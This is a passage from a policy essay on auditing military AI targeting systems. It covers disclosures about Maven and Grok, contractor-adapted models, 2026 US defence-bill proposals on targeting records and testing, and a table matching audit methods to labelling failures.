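Outside groups and the force that carried out a strike usually hold different parts of the evidence. A human rights group may be able to interview a dead man's family and employer but not see why a program flagged him. The force can read his file but may have no access to the place where he died. An audit of the label needs both kinds of evidence, so a force that refuses to show its files to outsiders should at least compare them with what outside groups publish.

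Even basic facts, such as which software a force used, often become public by accident. In March 2026, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson revealed that the American military had used Maven in targeting since at least 2019. In June, a Pentagon official stated in a sworn declaration, filed in a lawsuit against the company xAI, that a version of its chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven. The official linked that work to strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Neither disclosure came from an audit, and neither included a label or an error rate.

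Using contractors spreads the evidence across more organizations. For example, Scale AI adapted a model trained by Meta to make Defense Llama, a military planning model. An auditor might need Meta's records of the original training data, Scale AI's records of the adaptation, and the military force's records of the instructions and data the model receives. Tests of the public version can't replace this access. Drinkall tested public models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use will behave.

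A force can also change suppliers suddenly. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic had proposed for its contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. If one model replaces another inside a targeting system, earlier audit results may no longer apply, even if the annotation guide and the operators' screen are unchanged. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to report every change of model and to let a security-cleared auditor from outside the command using the system repeat the tests.

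### What the US Congress proposed in 2026

Congress pursued new American rules mainly through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

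The House draft focuses more on decision-support systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or recommends the use of force, including software for "target development". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Rules that have so far applied mainly to weapons would then cover a program like the payroll one.

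Senators Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed, respectively, requiring tests with a realistic civilian presence and having people review uncertain or anomalous outputs. Under Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal, the defense secretary could waive a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement only if, among other conditions, the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. That comparison would be useful if the weapon and the operators were both judged by the correct legal standard. If a test counts teachers as members of an armed group, a program that flags them all will appear to outperform a careful analyst who leaves them out.

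Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills provides for reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm, and that most focus on technical failures. The proposed repository has the same weakness, because a program that flags a teacher when its annotation guide defines teachers as members has worked as designed, and nobody may think to report an incident. The duty to keep records is more promising, but it will expose a wrong definition only if the Pentagon interprets "logic" to include the annotation guide and its earlier versions.

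By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators usually settle on a compromise in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change.

Others urged Congress to do more. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI might select targets faster than people could verify them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for robust limits in the defence bill. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, urged legislators to question defence officials about AI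 targeting and protections against civilian harm. Legislators could start by asking what the department's testers count as an error and which lawyer approved that definition.

### Which audit finds which failure

No single audit detects every failure, and several work only if the auditor arranges certain conditions in advance. The table omits general benchmarks because they do not test a force's own label.

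| Failure | Held-out test | Guide audit | Relabelling by lawyers | Borderline cases | Tests by group and place | Check after strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide covers people whom the legal opinion protects | No | No, if the guide is clear | Yes, if lawyers use the opinion | Yes, if the set includes such people | No | Only if investigators learn what the person did |
| Annotators followed unwritten or conflicting rules | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
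| The force chose a disputed reading of the law | No | No | Only with lawyers who hold other readings | Yes, with an answer for each reading | No | No |
| Civilians in one group share the signs of fighters | Only as part of an average | No | No | Yes, if the set includes them | Yes | Sometimes |
| A record is out of date | No | No | Only if the file shows its age | No | No | Yes, but after the harm |
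| Officers lowered the threshold | Only if repeated at the new setting | No | Only with a sample of current flags | Only if repeated at the new setting | Only if repeated at the new setting | Sometimes |
| A new or compressed model behaves differently | Yes, if repeated | Yes, if repeated | No | Yes, if repeated | Yes, if repeated | Sometimes |
| The program misses members of the class | Yes, as the guide defines them | Yes, as the guide defines them | Only with a sample of unflagged people | Sometimes | Yes, as the guide defines them | No |
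| Operators approve flags without checking them | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the force keeps logs |
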